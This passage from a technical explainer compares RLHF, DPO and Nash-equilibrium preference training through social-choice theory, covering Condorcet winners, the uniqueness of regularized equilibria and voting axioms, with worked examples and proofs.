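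Shi and colleagues also apply their conditions to errors in the preference model. A trained model's estimates distort the true probabilities, but the solution is still the Condorcet winner if the estimate for every pair of different responses is on the correct side of 1/2 and the estimate for a response against itself is 1/2. Their proof uses only these two conditions, so the errors may differ from pair to pair. Smith consistency also requires the estimates of P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in the NLHF paper, don't guarantee this.

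*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each response as a vector and computes a score for each pair that is guaranteed to change sign when the two responses are swapped. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, so the score is the log-odds. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the score is a difference of two rewards. A developer with such a model could use either the probability or the log-odds as the payoff without training a new preference model.

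### What the conditions leave open

Smith consistency determines which responses can appear but not how often they appear. Suppose A beats B by a large majority, while B beats C and C beats A with 60 percent majorities. In a three-way cycle with a symmetric payoff, each response's probability is proportional to the payoff in the comparison between the other two. C's probability therefore depends on how decisively A beats B.

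| Payoff | C's probability if A beats B 99 percent of the time | If 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Only which side has the majority | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The top row is Kreweras's version of maximal lotteries. Its payoff jumps at 1/2, so the theorem on continuous payoffs doesn't apply, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent. With log-odds and no KL penalty, C's probability approaches 1 as the majority for A over B approaches unanimity, even though 60 percent of raters prefer B to C. The infinite payoff that weakened the KL penalty also makes the policy mix less.

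One solution is to cap the log-odds, for instance at the value for 99 percent. The capped payoff is still symmetric and negative below 1/2, so it meets all of Shi and colleagues' conditions, and it is finite even for unanimous pairs. It gives exactly the RLHF policy for Bradley–Terry preferences that never exceed 99 percent. For stronger preferences, the difference in tilt between two responses stays below a fixed limit, and the reference policy keeps some influence. However, the cap is arbitrary, and a developer would have to choose it along with τ.

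### Matching a target policy

Some researchers want a policy to mix over the right responses in proportions that match raters' preferences, so that if 51 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, the model gives it 51 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching and take the idea from Xiao and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed the target π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)) for Bradley–Terry preferences. In the email example, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Without a penalty, the Nash policies of the probability game and the log-odds game both always give A.

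Shi and colleagues prove that no reasonable payoff can fix this. Their theorem covers any target π* that gives every response positive probability, under these assumptions:

- A response playing against itself earns the same constant C, whatever the target and the number of responses n.
- The payoff of y against a different response y' is f(π*(y)/π*(y')), where f is a smooth function that doesn't depend on the target or on n.

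Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio π*(y)/π*(y') is the odds that y beats y', so the second assumption requires only that the payoff depend smoothly on the preference probability. By the theorem, no such payoff makes π* the unique solution for every target.

The proof first shows that, if π* is the unique solution, it must earn the same amount against every opposing response. Small shifts of probability between two responses then turn this requirement into an equation for f, whose only solutions have the form

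f(x) = a/x + b.

Substituting this back gives b = C + (n − 1)·a, where n is the number of possible responses. The payoff therefore has to depend on n unless it is constant, and with a constant payoff every policy is a solution. If we allow dependence on n, a payoff of −π*(y')/π*(y) for different responses and n − 1 for identical ones works. But for a language model, n is enormous and unknown.

Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work. They also leave out the KL penalty, and adding one changes the answer. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the log-odds game has the solution π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which is exactly the target. The last row of the table for L, M and H is an example, with probabilities 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12. The developer doesn't need to know n for this, because a KL penalty toward the uniform policy equals an entropy bonus up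 to a constant.

Such a penalty is of limited use for language models, since almost all text sampled uniformly from all possible texts is gibberish. With a realistic reference policy μ, RLHF multiplies the target by μ(y), so the resulting policy no longer matches the target. Xiao and colleagues therefore changed the penalty in RLHF, and Shi and colleagues suggest that games may need a similar change.

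### Judging the payoff by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath approach the choice of payoff by asking how one should evaluate a model if preference comparisons are the only evidence. They require two things of a score for a policy against an opponent:

- If there is one prompt and each side always gives one response, the score is an increasing function h of the probability that the policy's response wins.
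- If the policy is a mixture of two policies, its score is the weighted average of their scores. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The only scores that meet both requirements are averages of h(P(y ≻ y')), called h-win rates. Every distribution over responses is a mixture of single responses, so the requirement on single responses determines the score for every other distribution. The requirements exclude, for example, a model's accuracy at ranking the pairs in a fixed dataset, since the model may almost never produce those responses.

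The argument applies equally to probabilities and log-odds, because both are increasing functions of the preference probability. It does count against RLHF's fitted reward when Bradley–Terry fails, because average reward is an h-win rate, up to a constant, only if reward differences are the true log-odds. A developer who wants log-odds without assuming Bradley–Terry can estimate each preference probability directly and convert it.

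The requirement about mixtures is also restrictive, because if a policy's score is a weighted average over its responses, some single response always achieves the highest score against a given opponent. A developer who values variety for its own sake would reject this requirement, as would anyone who wants preference matching.

Zhang and Ranganath see no reason why the game should be constant-sum, and they mention h = ln as an alternative in which each player maximizes its own average log-probability of winning. Shi and colleagues' conditions suggest a reason to keep the game constant-sum. In the example with D, the game with h = ln has an equilibrium in which both players give D 39 percent of the time, although D loses to every other response.

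In practice, the choice of h may matter less than how well training works. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, with probabilities, log-probabilities or log-odds as the payoff against a fixed opponent. They combined each payoff with four penalty strengths and three ways of obtaining the preference probabilities, then measured the ordinary win rate against the starting model.

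No payoff was consistently best. At a penalty of 0.1, probabilities had a win rate of 68 percent and log-odds 50 percent on one dataset, when training and evaluation used the same preference model. On the other dataset, with a fitted Bradley–Terry reward, log-odds had a win rate of 67 percent and probabilities 54 percent. Across all runs, the distributions of win rates for the three payoffs were statistically indistinguishable, while runs with a lower training loss had clearly higher win rates. Because the same penalty is not equally strong for every payoff, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of h, but they do show that two targets can differ by less than the error in reaching either one.

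## Whether a solution exists and whether there is only one

Asking whether the RLHF policy equals the Nash policy assumes that exactly one Nash policy exists. Without a KL penalty there may be none or infinitely many, but with a penalty and finitely many responses there is always exactly one. As the penalty shrinks to zero, this policy approaches the unregularized Nash policy closest to the reference policy μ.

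### Games with no solution

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a Nash policy when there are finitely many responses, but there may be none when there are infinitely many. Suppose each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Under any policy, the probability of naming a number above N falls to zero as N grows, so an opponent can win almost every time by always naming a large enough number. Every policy therefore loses to some other policy, and none is a Nash policy.

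Bradley–Terry preferences can have this problem too. If there is a response with reward n for every positive whole number n, each response loses to the next one. No response has the highest reward, so reward maximization has no solution either.

A limit on length makes the set of possible texts finite, so a language model's preference game has a solution. But the limit may also determine the solution. If raters always prefer the longer of two answers, every Nash policy gives answers of the maximum length, and doubling the limit doubles their length.

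With a KL penalty, the game has a solution even without a length limit, but RLHF may not. In the equilibrium condition π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ), the exponential is at most e^(1/τ) because win rates cannot exceed 1. The weights therefore have a finite sum for any μ, and Schauder's fixed-point theorem gives a solution. RLHF uses the weights μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and the rewards in this example have no upper limit. Suppose μ gives the response with reward n the probability 2^(−n). The sum is then finite only if β is greater than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. For smaller β, the reward minus the penalty can be made arbitrarily large, so RLHF has no best policy even though a single reward explains every comparison.

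From here on, the number of responses is finite.

### Games with many solutions

If two policies each win at least half the time against every opponent, so does any mixture of them. A game therefore has either one Nash policy or infinitely many, as *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) notes for the equilibria of all zero-sum games. If two responses tie for the highest reward, there are infinitely many. Such ties are plausible because a language model can write the same answer with or without a comma.

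There can also be many solutions even when no two responses tie. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. A fourth response, D, beats A 70 percent of the time and loses to both B and C 60 percent of the time, so there is no Condorcet winner. The even mixture of A, B and C is a Nash policy, because D wins against it (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 1/2 of the time. The policy that gives A, B and D with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 is also a Nash policy, because all four responses win half the time against it.

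This happens only if D beats A exactly 70 percent of the time. The table gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D when that figure changes slightly.

| D beats A | Nash policy, no penalty | Nash policy, τ = 0.008 and uniform μ |
|---|---|---|
| 69 percent | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.28, 0.41, 0.21, 0.10 |
| 70 percent | Both policies above and every mixture of them | 0.27, 0.42, 0.18, 0.12 |
| 71 percent | 0.24, 0.51, 0, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.44, 0.16, 0.14 |

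Without a KL penalty, a change of two percentage points in one comparison takes C from a third of the Nash policy's responses to none. With four responses and no KL penalty, the Nash policy can jump from one mixture to another. Munos and colleagues argued that it responds smoothly to small changes in the population, which is true in their three-response example.

### An odd number of votes

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in *A Theorem on Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (1997) that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium if all payoffs between different responses are odd integers. Fisher and Ryan had proved this in 1992 for payoffs of 1 and −1, and Le Breton extended the result in 2005 to a broader condition on the payoffs.

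To apply the theorem, take the payoff to be the number of raters who prefer y minus the number who prefer y'. This only shifts and rescales the preference probabilities, so the Nash policies stay the same. If an odd number of raters each give a strict ranking, the payoff between any two different responses is odd. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) states the result in this form: with an odd number of voters and no indifference, there is always exactly one maximal lottery.

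According to *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013), Laffond and colleagues' proof uses parity (whether numbers are odd or even). The following argument does too. Suppose there were two different Nash policies, p and q, and let S be the set of responses that at least one of them gives.

1. *Every response in S ties with p and with q.* The average of p and q is a Nash policy too, and it gives every response in S. Two Nash policies always tie, since neither can lose to the other. No single response beats p, so the average can tie with p only if every response it gives ties with p. The same holds for q.
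2. *The margins within S have two independent solutions.* Let M be the table of margins between responses in S. Step 1 says that Mp = 0 and Mq = 0, so the rank of M is at most |S| − 2.
3. *A table for an even number of responses is invertible.* Take any k responses, with k even. If we keep only the remainders after division by 2, their table has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Its square has k − 1 on the diagonal and k − 2 elsewhere, which again leaves remainders of 1 and 0. The square is therefore the identity matrix modulo 2, so the determinant of the original table is odd and cannot be zero.
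4. *This is a contradiction.* Either S itself or S without one response has an even number of members. The rank of M is therefore at least |S| − 1.

Step 3 also implies that the Nash policy gives positive probability to an odd number of responses. If the number were even, their table M would be invertible, so the equation Mp = 0 from step 1 would force p = 0, which is impossible because the probabilities in p sum to 1.

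The number of votes can differ between pairs, as long as it is always odd. Each margin is then an odd number divided by an odd number of votes, so multiplying every margin by the product of all the vote counts gives odd integers. One label per pair therefore guarantees a unique Nash policy for the recorded votes. The theorem does not cover the example with D, because a majority of exactly 70 percent requires an even number of votes, such as seven out of ten.

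Parity doesn't apply to the decimals that a trained preference model outputs, but a weaker result helps. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that populations with more than one maximal lottery are exceptional, in that arbitrarily small changes to the preferences can restore uniqueness. But the policy can change abruptly near such an exception, as the table shows. A model that treats paraphrases as equally good will also produce these exceptions systematically.

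### Why a penalty leaves exactly one

In the regularized game, player one's payoff is P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ). Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for every τ > 0.

An equilibrium exists because the payoff is concave in π and convex in π', and Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem covers such payoffs. The preference term is linear in each player's policy, so the concavity comes from the first penalty and the convexity from the second.

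An equilibrium policy can give exactly the same responses as μ. It can't give any others, because the KL divergence would be infinite. If it left out a response that μ sometimes gives, moving a small probability ε onto that response would change the win rate by at most ε but lower the penalty by about τ·ε·ln(1/ε), which is larger once ε is small enough. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, each response's probability stays within a factor of e^(1/τ) of its value under μ. At τ = 0.008 this factor is about 10^54, so in practice the limit allows almost any change.

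*Uniqueness.* Suppose that (π₁, π₁') and (π₂, π₂') are both equilibria. For player one in the first equilibrium, the marginal value of giving y more often is, up to a constant,

v(y) = P(y ≻ π₁') − τ·ln(π₁(y)/μ(y)).

At an equilibrium v(y) must be the same for every y, or the player could gain by shifting probability toward a response with a higher value. Now take the difference between player one's marginal values in the two equilibria, multiply it by π₁(y) − π₂(y), and sum over all responses. The result is zero, because the marginal values are constant and the probabilities in each policy add up to 1. The same is true for player two. Adding both players' sums gives three kinds of terms:

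- P(π₁ ≻ π₁'), P(π₂ ≻ π₂') and the same two comparisons from player two's side, which add up to 2.
- P(π₁ ≻ π₂'), P(π₂ ≻ π₁') and the same two comparisons from player two's side, all with a minus sign, which add up to −2.
- −τ·[KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁) + KL(π₁', π₂') + KL(π₂', π₁')].

The preference terms cancel, so the sum of the four KL divergences must be zero. None of them can be negative, so each is zero, and the two equilibria are the same.

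*Both players use the same policy.* If (π, π') is an equilibrium, then so is (π', π), since the players can be swapped. The equilibrium is unique, so π = π'.

Munos and colleagues express the uniqueness step as an inequality, using Rosen's 1965 theorem on games with concave payoffs. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform μ. The proof adds up how much each player could gain by switching to the best reply. In a zero-sum game, this total is a strictly convex function of the two policies, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly at an equilibrium. Since a strictly convex function has at most one minimum, there is at most one equilibrium.

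The cancellation requires the two payoffs in each comparison to sum to a constant. It therefore also works for other symmetric payoffs, such as capped log-odds, but not when each player maximizes its own average log-probability of winning.

### Equilibrium between players who make mistakes

The equilibrium condition also describes players who misjudge their options. Suppose each player estimates every response's win rate against the other player's actual policy π', with a random error, and gives the response with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed with scale τ, the player gives y with probability proportional to exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). When both players choose this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. The Bradley–Terry formula comes from the same kind of error, made by the rater instead of the player.

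*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) traces the formula to McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 work on such equilibria. A non-uniform reference policy adds τ·ln μ(y) to the win rate of y, a fixed bias toward the responses μ favors. With τ = 0.008, a win-rate lead of 0.8 percentage points multiplies the odds of choosing the leading response over the other by e, or about 2.7. The RLHF policy has the same form, with rewards in place of win rates, but the player has no opponent to anticipate.

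This is only an analogy, since a trained model's randomness comes from the penalty and not from mistakes. But it shows how much uniqueness depends on the players having opposed interests, because other games can have several quantal response equilibria. Suppose two players each receive 1 when they give the same response, either A or B, and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.2 and a uniform μ, there are three equilibria: both give A about 99 percent of the time, both give B about 99 percent of the time, or both give each response half the time.

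### Which Nash policy a vanishing penalty selects

When the unregularized game has many solutions, the penalty chooses among them even as it shrinks to zero. Write π_τ for the regularized Nash policy and let ν be any unregularized Nash policy. An opponent of π_τ can't gain by switching to ν, so

P(ν ≻ π_τ) − τ·KL(ν, μ) ≤ 1/2 − τ·KL(π_τ, μ).

But ν never loses, so P(ν ≻ π_τ) is at least 1/2. It follows that

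KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(ν, μ).

The regularized policy is therefore never farther from μ than any unregularized Nash policy is, whatever the value of τ.

Next, consider an opponent that always gives y. The same equilibrium condition gives

P(y ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ·ln(1/μ(y)).

The last term goes to zero with τ, so any policy that π_τ approaches is an unregularized Nash policy. Holliday and colleagues prove this part and have checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant, but they do not identify which Nash policy is the limit. The first inequality implies that the limit is at least as close to μ as any other Nash policy. The Nash policies form a closed convex set and KL(ν, μ) is strictly convex in ν, so only one Nash policy is closest to μ, and π_τ approaches it.

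The reference policy μ still affects the solution in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. In the example where D beats A exactly 70 percent of the time, a uniform μ gives limiting probabilities of about 0.29, 0.41, 0.18 and 0.12 for A, B, C and D. If μ gives D a probability of only 0.01 and splits the rest evenly, the limiting probabilities are about 0.33, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.01.

Under Bradley–Terry, the Nash policies are all the distributions that put probability only on the highest-reward responses. The one closest to μ keeps μ's relative proportions among those responses. This policy is the limit found earlier for tied top rewards, and RLHF has the same limit.

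### Training in stages

The regularized Nash policy is unique only for a given reference policy μ. Developers often train in stages, using the output of each stage as the reference policy for the next, so the order of the stages can affect the final policy.

With fixed rewards and the same β, RLHF gives the same policy whichever of two sets of comparisons it trains on first. The two rounds of training multiply μ(y) by exp(r₁(y)/β) and exp(r₂(y)/β), and the product is the same in either order. In NLHF, the factors depend on win rates against the new policy, and those win rates depend on the reference policy, so the order can matter.

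Holliday and colleagues used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings that each cover four responses, to measure how much the order matters. They split each prompt's raters into two groups and computed the Nash policy after two stages, taking the groups in both orders. At τ = 0.01, about 18 to 21 percent of the sets had splits for which the order mattered noticeably, and the largest difference in those sets was typically substantial. In one example with a uniform initial reference policy, the final policy gave the first response 98 percent of the time under one order and the fourth response almost always under the other.

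### Conversations and other penalties

The result extends to conversations in which the user's replies are unpredictable. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) have raters compare two complete conversations. They argue that a single turn can be hard to judge because a clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user replies. They prove that the regularized game still has exactly one equilibrium.

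Their penalty is the KL divergence between the distributions over whole conversations under π and μ. The user's replies have the same probabilities under both policies, so these cancel in the ratio, and the penalty becomes a sum of expected KL divergences at each of the model's turns. We can then treat a policy as the distribution over conversations that it produces. Win rates are linear in this distribution, and any mixture of two such distributions also comes from some policy, so the earlier uniqueness argument works with inequalities in place of equal marginal values. The argument also covers a single reply if we treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a turn.

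The game therefore has a well-defined target in conversations, but that target may not be the reward-maximizing policy, as in the earlier example of the safe and risky actions.

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance. They state that the equilibrium exists and is unique for any convex measure, citing Sion's theorem. The theorem guarantees existence but not uniqueness. For example, a measure that is always zero is convex, but the game may then have infinitely many equilibria. A strictly convex measure is enough to guarantee uniqueness. In a constant-sum game, players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, so two different equilibrium policies would both be best replies to the same opponent. This is impossible with a strictly convex measure, because there is then only one best reply.

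This covers the forward KL divergence, KL(μ, π), when μ gives every response a positive probability. Tang and colleagues' proof that training converges requires a stronger condition, which forward KL alone does not meet. A combination of forward and ordinary KL can meet it, and gave their best results with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5 percent without a penalty to 35.4 percent with the combined penalty.

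A strongly convex penalty also limits the effect of errors in the preference model. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study preferences that depend on a score computed from the features of both responses, where swapping the responses changes the score's sign. This model can represent cyclic preferences. They bound how much an opponent could gain in the true game against the equilibrium policy of the estimated game. With any strongly convex penalty, this gain is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, whereas without one their argument gives a bound proportional to the error itself. The constant in the squared bound grows as the penalty weakens, so the bound is loose at very small τ.

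### Neural networks

Munos and colleagues prove that training converges to the equilibrium, assuming the policy has a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the current policy against a blend of that policy and μ. After T updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.008, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 1.25 million updates, although actual convergence may be much faster.

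With a neural network, the payoff is generally not concave in the network's parameters. Suppose a model outputs A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise. The win rate is linear in this probability but S-shaped in θ, so training can be very slow where the curve is flat. The equilibrium does not change, because the model can still produce every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

If the network can't produce every policy, there may be no equilibrium among the policies it can produce. For example, developers sometimes make a model always output its most probable response. If preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, the only available policies are to always output A, always output B or always output C, and each of these loses to another. With a uniform μ, the KL penalty is the same for all three, so it doesn't create an equilibrium. Choosing at random among several models would restore a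 solution, but developers would have to keep all of them.

Holliday and colleagues tested how close training comes to the computed targets. They trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo models on CoVal rankings with DPO and with an adapted version of Nash-MD. The DPO models closely matched the RLHF formula. The Nash-MD models were usually close to the equilibrium, but some were far from it. In some of these cases, the equilibrium put almost all its probability on a response that raters strongly supported but the original model almost never produced. Training instead increased the probability of a different response that had started out more likely, and changing the training settings did not fix this.

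## What regularization does to the choice of the majority's winner

Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. With a penalty of any strength τ > 0, it sometimes gives other responses, because each response's probability at equilibrium is at least e^(−1/τ) times its probability under the reference policy μ. The RLHF policy also keeps every response at any penalty strength β > 0. Neither method is therefore strictly Condorcet consistent with a penalty, but the winner's probability may still be close to 1.

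### A lower bound on the winner's probability

Let W be the Condorcet winner, and suppose it beats every rival by a margin of at least δ, so that P(W ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 + δ. Write q for the probability that the regularized Nash policy π* gives W. We can bound q from two facts:

- W ties when π* gives W and wins with probability at least 1/2 + δ when it gives anything else. So P(W ≻ π*) ≥ 1/2 + δ·(1 − q).
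- An opponent of π* can't gain by switching to "always W". As the last section showed, this implies P(W ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ·ln(1/μ(W)).

Together they give

q ≥ 1 − (τ/δ)·ln(1/μ(W)).

The logarithm is large for a long response because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If μ gives each of 100 tokens a probability of about 0.61, the response has probability e^(−50). Suppose it beats every rival 60 percent of the time, so δ = 0.1. This argument then guarantees it a probability of 90 percent only if τ is at most 0.0002, which is one fortieth of the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used.

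This bound is too pessimistic, because it uses the equilibrium condition for only one opponent. The full condition gives a better one:

1. Let m be W's average margin over its rivals, weighted by their probabilities under π*. Then m ≥ δ, and W's win rate against π* is 1/2 + (1 − q)·m.
2. The policy π* ties with itself, so the rivals' average win rate must be 1/2 − q·m. W therefore leads the average rival by exactly m.
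3. At equilibrium, a lead divided by τ equals a difference in tilt. So m/τ is ln(q/μ(W)) minus the rivals' average of ln(π*(y)/μ(y)).
4. That average is at least ln((1 − q)/(1 − μ(W))), because the KL divergence between the two distributions over the rivals alone cannot be negative.

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) ≥ e^(δ/τ) · μ(W)/(1 − μ(W)).

Training therefore multiplies W's odds by at least e^(δ/τ). The bound is exact when W beats every rival by the same margin δ and the rivals tie with each other. The table shows the largest τ at which each bound guarantees W a probability of 90 percent when δ = 0.1.

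| μ(W) | First bound | Bound on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| e^(−50) | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| e^(−200) | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

At τ = 0.008, a 60 percent majority multiplies the winner's odds by at least e^12.5, or about 270,000. This is enough to raise a response's probability from one in 30,000 to 90 percent. But a response that starts at e^(−50) could still end at about e^(−37.5), so the regularized Nash policy would almost never produce it even though it is a clear Condorcet winner. It would have to beat every rival about 92 percent of the time to be guaranteed a probability of 90 percent at this τ.

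The problem is smaller if we count answers instead of exact texts. If raters judge all paraphrases of W alike, the paraphrases have the same win rate and the same tilt, so we can add up their probabilities and treat them as one response. If μ produces some version of W 1 percent of the time, the second row of the table applies, and a τ of 0.015 is enough.

The bound on the odds also implies that the regularized Nash policy gives a Condorcet winner more often than μ does, for every τ and μ. The RLHF policy can give the winner less often, as it does with the five raters below.

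When there is no Condorcet winner, a version of the first bound limits how often π* picks a response outside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat everything outside it. Let ν be an unregularized Nash policy, and suppose it beats each response outside the set by at least δ. An opponent of π* can't gain by switching to ν, so the total probability π* gives to responses outside the set is at most (τ/δ)·KL(ν, μ).

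### The five raters at different penalties

In the five-rater example, two raters rank X, Y, Z and three rank Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner, but RLHF with equal sampling favors X. The two regularized policies below use a uniform reference policy and set β = 4τ, which makes the penalties roughly comparable.

| τ | Regularized Nash (X, Y, Z) | RLHF, β = 4τ (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372, 0.270, 0.359 | 0.384, 0.261, 0.356 |
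| 0.433 | 0.400, 0.200, 0.400 | 0.445, 0.182, 0.373 |
| 0.2 | 0.395, 0.111, 0.493 | 0.547, 0.079, 0.374 |
| 0.1 | 0.306, 0.051, 0.643 | 0.672, 0.014, 0.314 |
| 0.05 | 0.146, 0.026, 0.828 | 0.821, below 0.001, 0.179 |

At τ = 1 the policies are nearly the same, and both favor X. As the penalty weakens, the RLHF policy shifts further toward X, while the Nash policy shifts toward Z.

To find where the Nash policy turns, compare the win rates of X and Z against it. X's exceeds Z's by

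0.5·π*(Y) − 0.1.

X's advantage comes entirely from its unanimous win over Y, so X leads only while Y's probability under the policy is above 0.2. At the turning point, Y has probability 0.2, and X and Z have 0.4 each. X's win rate is then 0.3 higher than Y's, and X is twice as probable as Y, so τ·ln 2 = 0.3 and τ is about 0.433.

This is the earlier formula with π*(Y) in place of Y's share of the comparison data. That share stays fixed during RLHF training, but in the game the policy is its own opponent, so beating Y counts for less as the policy learns to produce Y less often.

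The turning point also depends on the reference policy. Suppose μ gives Y 90 percent of the time and X and Z 5 percent each, as a weak starting model might. The Nash policy then raises X's probability more than Z's until τ falls below about 0.084. Y has the lowest win rate against any policy, so training can only make it rarer. If μ gives Y less than a fifth of the time, the Nash policy therefore raises Z's probability more than X's at every τ.

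### Why strong penalties make the rankings agree

The five-rater example follows a general pattern. When τ is large, π* stays close to μ, so the win rate of y against π* is close to its win rate against μ, and the tilt of y is approximately P(y ≻ μ)/τ. A reward fitted to pairs sampled from μ orders responses by the same win rates, and Halpern and colleagues note that the ratio of the RLHF policy to μ keeps this order at every β. With a strong enough penalty, the tilts therefore have the same order under both methods, apart from ties, for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

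If y's win rate against μ exceeds that of y' by γ, π* raises y more than y' whenever τ is greater than 1/(2γ). This is because training with regularization strength τ changes the odds between any two groups of responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). It therefore moves at most 1/(4τ) of the total probability, which can change one response's lead over another by at most 1/(2τ). For X and Z, this guarantees agreement only when τ is above 7.5, far above the actual turning point of 0.433.

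Identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses win probabilities against a fixed opponent, ranks responses this way at every τ if the opponent is μ. Holliday and colleagues show that when IPO trains on a fixed dataset of complete rankings and samples all pairs equally, its target policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's Borda score. The Borda score is the number of pairwise votes a response wins.

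The agreement depends on where the comparisons come from. Suppose the developer reuses data from another model in which Y makes up only 10 percent of the responses. The fitted reward then ranks Z, the Condorcet winner, first, so RLHF raises Z the most at every β. But the Nash policy with a uniform μ and τ above 0.433 still raises X the most.

Agreement in ranking also matters little when training barely changes the model. At τ = 1, the five-rater policy produces Y 27 percent of the time, even though Y loses to both of the others.

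### Which voting axioms survive the penalty

Voting theorists judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies, and the usual axioms don't involve a reference policy. In their November 2026 analysis, Holliday and colleagues treat each training method as a rule that takes a reference policy and a set of raters' comparisons and returns a new policy. They leave out how a neural network generalizes from one response to similar ones, so any odd behavior comes from the aggregation.

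The first axiom is monotonicity: moving a response up in a rater's ranking should never make it less likely. DPO, and therefore RLHF's target, satisfies this axiom for every β, but the unregularized Nash policy violates it. In the earlier example, moving B above C made B less likely, because the policy gave C less often and this helped A, which beats B.

A strong penalty weakens this chain of effects because it keeps C's probability from falling far. With a uniform reference policy, the same change in rankings makes B more likely when τ is above about 0.055 and less likely when τ is below that.

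Holliday and colleagues find that if each rater ranks the responses, with or without ties, regularized NLHF is monotone for all preferences and all reference policies exactly when τ ≥ 1/8. If raters' comparisons need not form a ranking, the threshold is 3/8. The thresholds differ because the proof depends on how inconsistent the margins among three responses can be, and arbitrary comparisons allow three times as much inconsistency as rankings do.

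These are strong penalties. At τ = 1/8, a 60 percent majority guarantees only that the winner's odds grow by a factor of at least e^0.8, or about 2.2. A Condorcet winner that starts at 10 percent might then reach only 20 percent. A developer who wants monotonicity in every case has to give up most of the concentration on the majority's winner. The τ of 0.008 used by Munos and colleagues is far below the threshold.

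The violations also occur with real rankings. Holliday and colleagues took rankings from CoVal, which has an average of about 17 raters per prompt, and reference probabilities from base models. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B gave two of the four responses almost all the probability. When one rater moved a response up, its probability under the regularized Nash policy at τ = 0.01 fell from 0.59 to 0.45. With a uniform reference policy, another such change lowered a response's probability from 0.73 to 0.53.

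Holliday and colleagues measured how common this is only among sets of rankings in which one rater could change some probability by at least one percentage point. About 5 percent of these sets had a violation at least that large at τ = 0.01, and none did at τ = 0.1. Depending on the settings, only 13 to 332 of the 1,399 sets were this sensitive, so violations are rare overall. They reasonably argue that this rarity is not very reassuring if it arises mainly because one rater seldom has much effect.

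The second axiom concerns new raters. *Positive involvement* requires that adding a rater who ranks a response first never makes that response less likely, and *negative involvement* requires that adding one who ranks it last never makes it more likely. Both methods violate both axioms at every penalty strength, and DPO has the largest violations. With reference probabilities from Mistral-Nemo and β = 0.1, adding a rater who ranked a response first lowered its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. In another case with Qwen2.5-7B, adding a rater who ranked a response last raised its probability from 0.07 to above 0.99.

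This can happen even though the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score when raters give complete rankings and all pairs are equally common, and a new rater's first choice gains the most Borda points. Rewards are measured in log-odds, so one more win adds little to a response that almost always wins and much more to one that usually loses. The new rater's second choice can therefore gain more reward than the first. If the reference policy puts nearly all its probability on that second choice, the change in the reward gap between the two decides the outcome, and at β = 0.1 the tilt is ten times the gap. With a uniform reference policy, Holliday and colleagues found negligible violations for DPO in CoVal but still large ones for NLHF.

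Their third axiom is independence from training order, which the last section covered. DPO satisfies it and NLHF doesn't. The table also includes the result about Condorcet winners derived above.

| Property | RLHF or DPO target | Regularized Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a response up in a ranking never lowers its probability | Yes | Only if τ ≥ 1/8 |
| Adding a rater who ranks a response first never lowers its probability | No | No |
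| The order of two training stages doesn't matter | Yes | No |
| A Condorcet winner never falls below its reference probability | No | Yes |

Tilting the reference policy by Borda scores instead of fitted rewards satisfies the first three properties. It fails the fourth, because X has a higher Borda score than Z in the five-rater example.

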